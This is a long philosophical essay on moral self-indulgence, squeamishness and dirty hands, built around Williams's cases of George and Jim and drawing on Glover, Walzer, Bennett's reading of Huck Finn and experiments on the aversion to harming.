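# Moral self-indulgence, squeamishness and the charge of keeping one's hands clean

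## The accusations and the cases used to test them

Moral self-indulgence is the fault of acting out of concern for one's own virtue, or for one's image of oneself as a good person, when the situation calls for concern for someone else. Critics usually accuse people who refuse to do something they think wrong, although refusing will leave others worse off. People who go along with the wrong thing and feel bad about it attract a similar suspicion. Philosophers, theologians, playwrights and political writers have argued about the charge, and it also comes up in ordinary life when someone turns down a job on grounds of conscience, or keeps a job and apologises for it.

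Four accusations recur. People who refuse to act may be accused of squeamishness, of mistaking their distaste for an unpleasant act for a reason not to do it. The harsher clean-hands charge is that they are protecting their own purity and letting other people suffer the consequences. People who take part and feel guilty may be accused of wallowing in guilt instead of doing anything for the people harmed. They may also be accused of rather enjoying their position and admiring themselves for being able to bear getting their hands dirty.

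### George and Jim

Philosophers often test these accusations on two invented cases from Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarian ethics and Bernard Williams attacked it.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, which narrows the choice of jobs. His wife has to go out to work to keep the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes that kind of warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the post will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal. Alarm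 about this other man is part of why he wants George to have the post. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work. (People weighing jobs at the companies that train the most capable AI models hear much the same argument.)

Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives by accident in the central square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied up twenty Indians against a wall. The captain explains that they were picked at random from the inhabitants after protests against the government and are about to be killed as a warning to others. Because Jim is an honoured foreign visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty, as he was about to do when Jim arrived. Jim has no chance of grabbing a gun and rescuing anyone. The captives and the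 other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to take it.

A utilitarian will say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that the moral value of an action always lies in its consequences. Utilitarians measure those consequences in happiness, or in people getting what they want. In the version Smart defended, the right act is the available act with the best total results for all human beings, or perhaps for all creatures that can feel.

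If Jim refuses, twenty people die, and if he accepts and the captain keeps his word, one dies. If Jim thinks the captain will keep his word with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths if he shoots is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 20 = 20 − 19*p*, which is below twenty for any *p* above zero. So if only deaths count, Jim has a reason to shoot even when the captain is almost certainly lying. Williams made the same point about a similar case in the later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), where he noted that if the gunmen cheat, the outcome is no worse than if the agent had refused. George's case has no such figures, but if he took the job his family would be better off and the research would probably go more slowly, and little counts against taking it except his own objection to the work.

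Both answers rest on what Williams called negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. A consequentialist can hardly avoid this idea, because if only outcomes matter, it makes no difference in itself whether Jim shoots a captive or Pedro does so because Jim refused. Williams granted that if Jim refused, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him, "You could have prevented it."

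Williams objected that utilitarianism ignores the difference between what Jim does and what others do when he refuses. Pedro's killing of the captives results from Jim's refusal only in the sense that it would not have happened otherwise. Jim does not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "You left me no alternative." The captain and Pedro have their own plans, and Jim's refusal only leaves them room to carry those plans out. For a utilitarian, though, those plans help determine what Jim ought to do, and his duty would have been different if the captain had wanted something else. Williams thought this absurd when it overrides a commitment around which someone has built a life, as George may have built his around opposing chemical and biological weapons. He argued that demanding George drop this commitment whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it cuts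 him off from his own actions, and he called this an attack on George's integrity. "Integrity" here means wholeness and has little to do with honesty or uprightness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bernard Williams* (2006).

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Williams did not offer the stories of George and Jim as counterexamples to utilitarianism. He thought the utilitarian answer was wrong about George. He supposed it was probably right about Jim, but added that nobody could find this out by asking only the utilitarian's questions. The encyclopedia blurs this difference between the two verdicts, though Williams states it plainly in his half of the 1973 book. He also did not claim that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. On his definition, a person rejects consequentialism merely by holding that in some situations the right act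 leaves the world worse than another available act would have. Someone might think, for instance, that he should keep a promise even though several other people will keep theirs only if he breaks his.

Williams left mostly open why George should be free to refuse when Jim probably is not. He asked how far an objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters whether the people at risk are actual and present or hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. Jim's captives are in front of him, while no one who might one day die from the laboratory's work appears in George's story. A utilitarian will reply that if there are such people, their absence does not make their deaths any less bad.

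Williams knew that the cases were artificial. George's case arbitrarily limits his options. Jim's places him in the square with no history, so nobody can ask how he came to be dealing with the captain. Both cases assume that everyone knows what will follow from a refusal, which people making real decisions seldom do. But Williams thought such knowledge was sometimes available, and he had no patience with critics who avoided the problem by insisting that it never is.

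### Complicity and dirty hands

If they said yes, Jim would kill a man, while George would contribute, perhaps in a small way, to a weapons programme that other people run and that still others may use. George would be complicit, which means contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Forms of involvement in other people's wrongdoing vary a good deal in how bad they are. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) holds that a complicit contribution is still wrong in itself even when it is the right thing to do because it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

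The idea that a right act can still be a wrong also appears in discussions of dirty hands. To have dirty hands is to have done something wrong for the sake of a result that seemed to require it. The American political theorist Michael Walzer named the problem in 1973, borrowing the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes two of his examples. In one, a leader has a suspected terrorist tortured in the hope of saving hundreds of people. In the other, an honest candidate buys a corrupt ward boss's votes with a promise of school construction contracts. Walzer meant that it can be right to do these things even though they are wrong, so the politician who does them has something to feel guilty about.

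Many philosophers think it is a muddle to call an act both right and wrong. Kai Nielsen, who described himself as a weak consequentialist, held that a politician who picks the lesser of two evils will feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists, who think that certain acts are never permissible, reject the idea for the opposite reason. If the politician should not order the torture, then ordering it is wrong and not also right. Walzer himself later took a narrower view, on which only a threat to the survival of a whole community could justify dirty hands. That would rule out the case of the candidate and the ward boss.

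Walzer wrote in 1973 that we know the politician is a good man because he has scruples about the deal, and that we hope he will overcome them. This bears on the accusation of self-admiration, because if scruples are evidence of goodness, a person who acts against them has a reason to grow fond of them.

Politics may also change the question. Williams refused to treat dirty hands as George's and Jim's problem on a larger scale, because politicians act for citizens who expect results, and in settings, especially international relations, where people expect less morality. It is uncertain how much a person's private conscience should count in such a role, if at all. Walzer accepted that people can get their hands dirty in private life too.

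Some cases do not fit easily under either "self-indulgence" or "squeamishness". Aid agencies in refugee camps in the Congo have found armed factions exploiting their food and medicine. Leaving would abandon people in need, but staying helps to prolong the fighting. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein says that such agencies have "spattered hands", because they do not set out to do harm but are dirtied by what others do.

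### Guilt, shame and regret

The two accusations against people who take part concern their feelings, for which English has several words. In *Cousins of Regret*, Adam Morton describes guilt as the feeling that some authority, possibly imaginary, condemns you for a particular thing you did, and shame as the feeling that an onlooker, also possibly imaginary, finds you less than admirable. Regret is the painful thought that another course would have been better, and it need not have anything to do with morality. Miceli and Castelfranchi, in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, distinguish guilt from shame slightly differently, by whether people judge themselves harmful or inadequate.

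None of these feelings is good evidence that the person did wrong. Morton points out that people go on regretting choices they believe, on reflection, were correct. Williams used the term agent-regret for one such feeling, that of a lorry driver who has injured a child through no fault of his own. *Feeling Responsible* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that this differs from a bystander's regret because the driver caused the injury. If Jim shot one man to save nineteen, he might feel something like this for the rest of his life and still think he had chosen rightly.

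### Motive, effects and rightness

An accuser may be objecting to a person's motive, to the effects of what they did, or to the act itself as wrong. If George refuses the job because he cannot stop thinking about what chemical weapons do to people, his motive is not self-indulgent. The effects are probably bad, since the zealous man gets the post and George's children go on suffering. Whether the refusal is right depends on whether effects settle such questions, and consequentialists and their opponents disagree about that. If George instead refuses because he likes to think of himself as a man who would never touch such work, his motive is poor, but the effects are the same. If the refusal was permissible before, it is hard to see why vanity would make it impermissible. The vain refusal would do some good if the zealous man dropped out and the post stayed empty for two years.

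Williams thought the charge of moral self-indulgence was about motive. He wrote that a man who gets himself killed doing what he courageously takes to be his duty, in a project that does more harm than good, may be rash or foolish but is not morally self-indulgent.

Some moral theories make the rightness of an act depend more closely on its motive. In a standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody switches it to a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think switching it is permissible, but suppose the person at the switch wants the one worker dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* gives two answers from philosophers who reject consequentialism. If the basic wrong is using people as a means without their consent, he acts permissibly, because the five would have survived even if the siding had been empty. He acts wrongly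 if the basic wrong is aiming at evil. Anyone who argues that a refusal is wrong because the refuser's motive is bad therefore needs a theory of the second sort, and must accept its other implications.

An accuser who appeals to effects may mean what happened or what the person could have foreseen. On a strict consequentialist view, as Williams described it, someone can do the wrong thing while doing as well as anybody could have with the same information. George's older colleague is predicting how the rival will behave, and he might be mistaken. If George takes the job on his word and the rival would in fact have been lazy, George has made things worse, but nobody could reasonably blame him.

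An accuser may claim that a refusal led to avoidable deaths, that the person refused out of concern for his own purity, or that he should have acted. Someone who has shown one of these can easily go on as if he had shown all three. Suppose that Jim refuses to shoot one captive and Pedro kills all twenty. Nineteen of them need not have died, but Jim may have refused because he believed he must not kill an innocent man, not because he was thinking about his own purity. And a witness who catches Jim admiring his own restraint afterwards has not shown that he should have fired. Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. Williams warned that it is not at all easy to tell which motive is at work in somebody else or, as a very different matter, in oneself.

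Accusations against people who take part need the same care. If Jim shoots and then talks about his torment at dinner parties for ten years, his listeners may fairly call him vain, but the shot still saved nineteen people, and his vanity is no argument against it. The case is less simple if George takes the job and feels guilty about it, because the argument for taking it was that he would work more slowly than the other man. If his guilt takes up the attention he needs to do that, the complaint about his feelings also becomes a complaint about effects.

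## Squeamishness and the weight of moral feelings

To call someone squeamish is to accuse him of treating a feeling as if it were a reason. A utilitarian who brings this charge against Jim, should he refuse to shoot, can set it out as an argument:

1. Jim's horror at the thought of shooting a captive is an unpleasant experience that he will have if he shoots.
2. An unpleasant experience counts in a moral decision only for how bad it is, and Jim's counts no more than anybody else's.
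3. One man's distress, even if it lasts for life, is a small thing beside nineteen deaths.
4. So Jim's horror cannot justify a refusal.
5. If he refuses because of it, he is sparing himself something unpleasant at the cost of nineteen lives, which is weak and self-indulgent.

In his 1973 book with Smart, Williams called the charge of self-indulgent squeamishness a powerful weapon of utilitarianism, though he noted that non-utilitarians use it too. Some of them mean that there is something dishonourable about such self-indulgence, which a utilitarian cannot consistently say.

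Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, but Williams thought that a strict utilitarian should go further and give Jim's distress no weight at all. Suppose most people in a society cannot bear the sight of a harmless minority. If their discomfort counts simply because they feel it, a large and prejudiced enough majority could make it right to remove the minority. To avoid that conclusion, a utilitarian may ignore any pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But Jim's distress at doing what utilitarians think right is that kind of pain, so it would have to be ignored too.

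### Williams's reply

Williams rejected the first premise. Jim feels horror because he thinks that shooting the man would be wrong, and he does not regard the horror as a sort of nausea that will come over him if he pulls the trigger. Similarly, a bookkeeper might feel sick at the thought of signing accounts she believes to be false. Telling her that the sickness is mild and will soon pass does not show that the accounts are true, and working out how much it will hurt Jim to act against his belief does not show whether the belief is correct.

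So the charge of squeamishness will not move Jim unless he already shares the utilitarian's view of his feelings. Once he shares it, he will think his distress trivial beside nineteen lives, and the charge will add nothing. Williams concluded that the charge is only an invitation to look at his situation and his feelings as a utilitarian would, and that it adds no consideration Jim had overlooked.

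The charge can still be unnerving. Williams explained this by saying that most of us are at least partly not utilitarians, and that we grasp right and wrong partly through feelings like Jim's. Someone who came to see all such feelings as events outside his moral self would lose his sense of who he was. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, reads this as a psychological claim. A person who fully accepts utilitarianism has to see his own convictions as one dispensable set of projects among everybody's, and on this reading nobody can be deeply committed to convictions he sees that way. Venkatesh does not take Williams to mean that a conviction should never give way. A man who kept to his principles when Satan threatened humanity with untold suffering would be a dangerous fanatic.

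Williams did not show that Jim's belief is true, and he supposed that Jim should probably shoot. A utilitarian can therefore stop talking about squeamishness and ask Jim to defend the belief. Smart pressed people in a similar way when they stuck to a generally useful rule even though breaking it would do more good. He called this "rule worship", and he thought that anyone who puts a rule before preventing avoidable misery must answer a charge of heartlessness. Elizabeth Ashford, whose reply to Williams is discussed by Venkatesh, argues that any plausible moral theory will ask people to set aside their deepest commitments in an emergency. Jim, facing twenty men tied up against a wall, is surely in an emergency.

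A utilitarian can also judge Jim less harshly. Horror at killing is a good trait to have, because people who lack it are dangerous, even if it occasionally stops someone from doing the right thing. On this view, Jim's refusal would be a mistake that does him some credit. Alternatively, the utilitarian can try to show that the horror comes from a source that makes it a poor guide to right and wrong.

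### Huck Finn and Himmler

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a character who accuses himself of weakness. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a runaway slave. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. By what he was taught in rural Missouri, he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in the canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth, cannot get the words out, and says, "He's white." Huck, who narrates the novel, says he hadn't "the spunk of a rabbit".

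Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck can think of are reasons for turning his friend in. Huck has only a feeling against doing so, and he cannot defend it. It never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong. If it is weakness to let a feeling you cannot defend stop you from doing what your principles require, Huck was weak, and his friend got away because of it.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, is Bennett's example of the opposite result. Himmler told a meeting of SS generals that most of them knew what it was to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that sticking it out while remaining "decent fellows" had made them hard. Bennett takes him to be praising men who kept their human sympathies and acted against them, which Himmler thought more glorious than ceasing to feel. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed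 to a division in his mind. He had moral principles, though evil ones, and he thought a strong man overcomes pity to live up to them.

Bennett thought that principles should sometimes overrule sympathy. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor ought to hand the child over. He also thought it right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and right for an Allied soldier not to let ghastly incidents turn him into a pacifist. He refused to give his sympathies "a blank cheque in advance". He did not admire Huck's decision, after lying to the two men, to give up on morality and do whatever came handiest, because principles help people to behave decently when they are angry, depressed or self-absorbed. But he also wanted people to use their sympathies to check their principles. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he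 saw there made him almost a pacifist. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards believed that sinners deserved to burn for ever and seems to have felt so little pity for them that the belief never troubled him.

Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the whole novel, especially its last part, does not support the lessons Bennett drew from it. That may be so, but Bennett's argument needs only a boy who thinks and feels as Huck does in this one episode, and such a boy is believable.

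A utilitarian can accept nearly all of this, since slavery and genocide are monstrous by utilitarian standards too. Huck's feeling and the pity that Himmler wanted his men to overcome were both sympathy for the people who stood to suffer. The captives in the square will suffer whatever Jim does, and they are begging him to shoot. If his horror were simply sympathy for them, one would expect it to push him towards accepting the offer. It may instead be revulsion at the act of shooting a man.

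### Experiments on the aversion to harming

Psychologists have tried to separate the two. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, asked people to carry out violent acts they knew were harmless. Participants hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched somebody else do these things. A third did nonviolent things that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail into a block of wood. The researchers recruited 108 people and measured how much their blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress.

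In the minute before an act, the measure of blood vessel constriction rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform the violence, 34 in people about to watch it and 29 in the harmless group. If the participants had been reacting only to the thought of an injured victim, performing and watching should have affected them about equally. The performing and watching groups reported similar moods on a questionnaire, so they differed only in their physical responses. Physiological data from 33 participants were unusable because of equipment trouble and implausible readings. In a separate study, people whose vessels tightened more during a stressful arithmetic task were less willing to approve of pushing someone off an overloaded lifeboat to save the rest. The correlation was −0.31 among the 51 people with usable data, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, and it disappeared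 when the question required a yes or no answer.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes*, used questionnaires to ask people how upsetting they would find harmless acts that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and other people's pain, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. The same people judged how wrong it was to harm one person in order to save several. In the first experiment, with 330 participants, the two kinds of aversion predicted condemnation of the harm about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34. The second questioned 93 people who had judged the dilemmas two or three years earlier. Aversion to the acts still predicted their verdicts (0.31), while aversion to suffering added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for aversion to the acts. In a third experiment, which put the two sets of questions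 to separate groups of 73, the correlations were 0.49 for acts and a statistically insignificant 0.15 for suffering.

Miller and colleagues recognised that these dilemmas may understate the role of concern for victims. Someone who hates suffering will hate both the death of the one and the deaths of the five, and the two reactions may cancel out. Their last experiment avoided this problem by using a single victim, a terminally ill man who wants to die. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill him by each of 23 methods, a second rated how much he would suffer, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act out the killing in a film. The ratings of suffering and of upset predicted wrongness about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.66, and together accounted for 79 per cent of the variation between methods.

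Part of the reluctance to harm seems to be a response to how an act looks and feels, and a person can have it when nobody is in danger. It should also be absent during some acts that do cause harm. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing an order for torture, or pressing the button that releases a bomb, has none of the features that trigger this reluctance. A person's calm while signing is therefore no evidence about whether he should sign.

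People who accuse others of squeamishness may think that those willing to make the sacrifice care more about the lives at stake. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014) tested this in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, using four online studies of 194, 283, 190 and 232 Americans. In the first, people who approved of killing one to save several scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits (r = 0.29) and were more lenient about things like padding an expense account (r = 0.25). In the second, they said they would give slightly less of a $100 bonus to charity. In the third and fourth, participants' answers to the dilemmas were unrelated to their views on helping poor foreigners or on putting the greater good before their own family and comforts. Participants in the fourth could also keep or donate up to a dollar, and how much they donated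 was unrelated to their answers. The link with psychopathic traits disappeared in the third study and reappeared in the fourth.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, disagreed. Someone may approve of the killing because he cares about the five or because killing does not much bother him, and his answer to a single dilemma does not show which. Their method, as *Is it fair to kill one to save five* (2024) describes it, presents each dilemma in two versions with different outcomes, so that researchers can score a person's sensitivity to outcomes separately from his refusal to do harm whatever the outcome. Conway and colleagues concluded that approval of the sacrifice reflects real moral concern, in philosophers and in ordinary people.

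Both findings could be true, if some people approve of the sacrifice out of concern and others out of indifference. Kahane's group did show that a readiness to sacrifice one person is poor evidence of an impartial love of humanity. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper from the same group, reports that people who have given a kidney to a stranger tend to score higher than others on concern for people in distress. None of this shows whether Jim should shoot, since a callous man might give the right answer.

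### The debunking argument

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer have used findings of this kind to argue for utilitarianism. In Greene's account, people who refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley are moved by an instinctive aversion to "up-close-and-personal" harm, while those who accept the sacrifice have reasoned about costs and benefits. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson 2024) supports the second claim, reporting considerable evidence that reflective thinking goes with utilitarian answers when the person sacrificed is someone else. Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close quarters, so they developed strong feelings about shoving and stabbing but none about throwing a switch. Whether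 a killer uses his hands or a switch makes no moral difference, the argument continues, so we should give no weight to judgments that depend on it, which would include Jim's horror of the gun.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the science contributes very little to this argument. The argument depends on the claim that physical closeness is morally irrelevant. That claim comes from moral intuition, not brain scans, and the argument was supposed to let us do without such intuitions. A debunker can fairly answer that we still need psychology to discover which features of a case people are reacting to. Few people would still think their objection to a killing was a good one if they learned that they objected only because it involved pushing.

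But a debunker has to identify the feature that the feeling actually responds to. In their fourth experiment, Miller and colleagues gave 96 people dilemmas in which the harm was a side effect and involved no violent physical act. People who disliked acts such as the stage stabbing still tended to condemn the harm (the correlation was 0.31, against 0.38 for dilemmas with hands-on violence), though the link weakened to borderline significance when the researchers allowed for age, sex and religiosity. The researchers suggested that people can also acquire an aversion to the idea of doing harm, apart from any particular movement. If that is what Jim feels, a debunker has to say that it makes no moral difference whether Jim or Pedro kills a man, which is what Williams and the utilitarians disagreed about.

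### Which reluctance to trust

We can examine a reluctance by changing the details of the case and seeing whether it weakens. Miller and colleagues describe unpublished work in which people's blood pressure rose more at the thought of pulling the trigger of a pretend gun by hand than by an attached string. If using a string weakens the reluctance, it is at least partly about touching the trigger. Suppose, then, that the captain tells Jim he need not touch the gun, and that if he nods, Pedro will shoot one man and let the rest go. If Jim can nod easily, he was revolted by doing the shooting himself, and the charge of squeamishness has some force. If the nod horrifies him just as much, he is objecting to his own part in a man's death. He may be wrong to let that objection decide the matter, but calling him squeamish does not show that he is.

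Whether someone can explain a reluctance matters less than whether the feeling changes with the facts about the people affected. Huck could not explain his, and Himmler had plenty of explanations for overriding pity. Huck lost his resolve to turn in his friend Jim when Jim spoke to him. George can hardly be recoiling from how the work looks, since it involves only benches and notebooks. If the laboratory switched from weapons to vaccines, his reluctance would presumably disappear.

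## Moral self-indulgence as a motive

Someone whose reluctance passes this kind of check can still be accused, more harshly, of looking after his own goodness while other people suffer for it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover described this in 1975 as a possessive attitude towards one's own virtue. Williams took up the phrase in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, first published in 1976 and reprinted in 1981, and tried to work out what would have to be true of a person for the accusation to be fair.

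### Glover, Solzhenitsyn and the onion

Glover's paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), deals with excuses such as "If I don't do it, someone else will". Some people reply that others may do as they like, but they themselves will have no part in it. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Solzhenitsyn (1972) gave the rule of an ordinary brave man faced with a lie: "let that come into the world and even reign supreme—only not through me."

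A person can hold this principle and still care about consequences. He may object to nerve gas purely because of what it does to people, and refuse to be the one who brings that about. He differs from strict consequentialists in counting only the results of his own acts, not what others will do if he refuses. When the two views conflict, following the principle makes the overall result worse, and other people will probably suffer for it. A strict consequentialist, whose side Glover took, will say that anyone who ranks his own feelings or purity of character that high is too concerned with himself.

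Glover illustrated the fault with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. God learns that she once gave a beggar an onion, and he tells her guardian angel to hold out an onion and pull her to paradise by it. Other sinners grab hold of her to be pulled out too. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

Solzhenitsyn, whose name Glover borrowed, does not much resemble her. He was talking about the lies that a violent regime makes its subjects repeat, and he argued that violence cannot last without them, which implies that every refusal weakens the regime a little. He then told writers that they could do more than abstain: they could defeat the lie. Earlier in the lecture he called a writer an accomplice to all the evil done in his country. Glover himself allowed that Solzhenitsyn's example probably did enough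 good in Russia to be worth the risk on consequentialist grounds. The accusation of moral self-indulgence therefore needs a case in which refusing does no such good.

### Closing the exits

Williams considered only what he called reliable choices. In such a choice, a person can either do something detestable or not do it, and it is beyond reasonable doubt that if he does not, something worse by utilitarian standards will follow.

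Writers on both sides tend to deny that such choices occur. Utilitarians who are uneasy about recommending the detestable act argue that it no longer has the best consequences once its side effects are counted. Williams noticed that they seldom say how likely those side effects are. He thought that in an actual case, a clear-headed utilitarian would have to discount some of the effects that utilitarians stress most in the abstract.

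Opponents of utilitarianism argue similarly about hijackers, saying that people who make such threats can't be expected to keep their promises. Williams called this "a cop-out". Sometimes it is reasonable to bet that giving in will achieve nothing, but nobody can know in advance that this will always be so. He traced the argument to the idea that the vices come as a set, so that anyone capable of murder must also be a cheat, and he considered that bad psychology.

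Doubts about whether a threatener will keep his word also matter more in some cases than in others. Suppose hijackers will kill ten passengers unless an official kills one man who is not on the plane, and they keep their word with probability *p*. If the official refuses, ten people die. If he kills the man, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 10(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*, which is below ten only when *p* is greater than 0.1. An official who doubts that *p* is that high might fairly refuse. Jim has no such excuse, because the man he shoots would have died anyway. Williams accepted that the more horrible the act, the surer a person should be that it will work, and he asked readers to suppose that the case already allows for this.

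He thought both evasions came from looking for an argument from consequences to support a feeling that did not depend on consequences. Each side finds a factor that the example leaves out, notes that it is possible, and then treats it as probable.

### Caring about oneself caring

Suppose someone has a reliable choice and refuses to do what utilitarians think right. If "morally self-indulgent" meant only that he had knowingly, and for moral reasons, done what they think wrong, a utilitarian who used the phrase would just be restating his theory more rudely. The utilitarian presumably hopes to influence people who do not yet accept the theory, so he needs to point to a fault they already recognise. Williams took that fault to be a particular kind of motive.

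Acting against utility for moral reasons is not enough to justify the charge of moral self-indulgence. Williams said that a man who courageously gets himself killed in a misguided project is at worst rash or foolish. Acting against utility is not necessary for the charge either. Williams imagined a utilitarian who, for the sake of the general welfare, leaves "high and dry" someone who depends on him. One example would be a man who stops looking after his disabled brother, who has nobody else, because he has worked out that spending the same hours raising money would help more people. In some such cases, though not all, we would call him morally self-indulgent even though his arithmetic was correct.

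He is suspect partly because he does not seem to care much about any of the people he is helping. But helping people one could not name cannot be a fault in itself. Someone who acts to protect future generations from radiation cannot know who they will be, and nobody thinks worse of him for that. Williams concluded that the real suspicion is that the man cares less about other people than about "himself caring about other people". His picture of himself as a virtuous utilitarian moves him more than concern for anybody, including the brother he was specially asked to care for.

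Williams called a concern of this sort reflexive, because it is directed at the person who has it, and contrasted it with the first-order motive it replaces. A man may do something harmful out of his great love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A loyal person wants to stand by a friend, while someone with the reflexive motive wants to be a loyal person, or to keep seeing himself as one. Selfishness can be reflexive too. Williams thought that someone who acts on a conception of himself as selfish has "a chance of being a bit grander" than a man who simply grabs things, though he is unlikely to be nicer.

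Some people are not capable of the reflexive motive. Nobody can act to preserve his image of himself as generous unless he has the idea of generosity, and Williams thought that people can have some virtues without having the idea of them. Others have the idea but never apply it to themselves, which he called intelligent innocence. A person may also know that he is generous without being moved by that thought. How much harm the thought does depends on the virtue. Thinking of himself as brave may help a frightened person act bravely, but in other cases the thought tends to destroy the motive it describes.

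Williams did not condemn every thought about one's own character. Suppose a man asks himself what a generous person would do, answers correctly and acts on the answer. Williams thought this an odd way to deliberate, and perhaps a sign of a less developed moral outlook, but not self-indulgent. The man is consulting an imaginary ideal, not thinking about his own generosity. He becomes self-indulgent when, out of self-esteem, he thinks less about what somebody needs than about how he will display his own good character, and enjoys the thought that he will have displayed it. A generous person may enjoy giving too, but she takes pleasure in how things will be for the person she helps.

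A morally self-indulgent person's concern is misdirected, and Williams said that this affects what the person does. For example, someone who visits a friend in hospital because the friend is lonely will notice that the friend is tired and leave, while someone who visits in order to be a good friend may stay for the full hour.

This is also why it counts in someone's favour that he made a sacrifice. Williams mentioned the sacrifice in the case of the courageous man, and later explained that a person can make sacrifices while contemplating his own virtue, but that the space for such contemplation "becomes more constricted". Presumably seeing oneself as good gives only so much satisfaction, and a person who keeps making sacrifices beyond that point must want something else.

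This test provides useful but weak evidence. Some people would suffer to live up to a self-image, and a man in love with the part of Tristan might well die for it. The test also doesn't help Jim, because walking away involves little visible sacrifice, and shooting the man would probably be more painful. George gives up a salary when he turns down the laboratory job, but his wife and children go without it too.

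### Integrity and "not through me"

This argument was awkward for Williams, who had said that utilitarianism attacked George's integrity. If George refuses the job for the sake of his integrity, he seems to be just the sort of man Glover had in mind. Glover joked about this, imagining Jim explaining to the captives that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams before coming to South America, and so understood that he must preserve his integrity even if that meant the loss of nineteen lives. Glover said that the story of the onion applies to this imagined Jim.

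Williams argued that integrity is not a motive at all, and perhaps not even a virtue, though it is admirable. Generosity makes people want to help. Courage and self-control supply no particular wish, but they enable people to act on the good wishes they have. Integrity, he thought, does neither. A person displays it when he acts from the motives that are most deeply his and has the virtues needed to do so. If integrity were a motive, the thought that went with it could only be about oneself. So a parent cannot teach a child to display integrity, but she can bring the child up to care about something and to be strong enough to live accordingly.

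Motives need not appear in the thoughts they produce. A generous man does not reason from the premise that he is generous. If his generosity has a typical thought, Williams suggested, it is probably something like "I want to help". Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, makes a related point by noting that we need eyes to see, but our eyes do not appear among the things we see. Similarly, someone's reasons can depend on what he cares about without his thinking about himself when he weighs them.

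In her half of Taylor and Gaita (1981), *Integrity*, Gabriele Taylor also denied that integrity is a virtue like courage or generosity. She noted that English has adjectives for people with those virtues, "brave" and "generous", but none for someone with integrity. On her account a person with integrity keeps his self intact. She argued that George's life would fall apart if he took the job, because his opposition to biological warfare must rest on wider views about how to treat people, which also affect things like how he brings up his children. He would have to live by different standards at work and at home or adjust his views to suit the laboratory, and she doubted that he could do either without deceiving himself. In Taylor's description, George is moved by his opposition to the weapons, and the damage to his life is what would happen if he went against it. He would also be protecting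 his own wholeness at other people's expense, as an accuser might charge, only if he were thinking about it.

In the master's thesis *The Meaning of Integrity*, Marshall (2025) goes further and argues that, for Williams, integrity belongs to anyone whose motives are stable enough for us to regard them as an agent, and is not an admirable quality that some people have more of than others. This fits parts of the 1973 argument but is hard to reconcile with the later essay, where Williams called integrity "an admirable human property" and described the strengths a person needs in order to show it.

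Someone who says "not through me" mentions himself, and Williams admitted that this goes at least a step beyond a simple refusal. But he held that the words express no motive. A person who is determined not to do something himself must have some reason, and the words do not state it.

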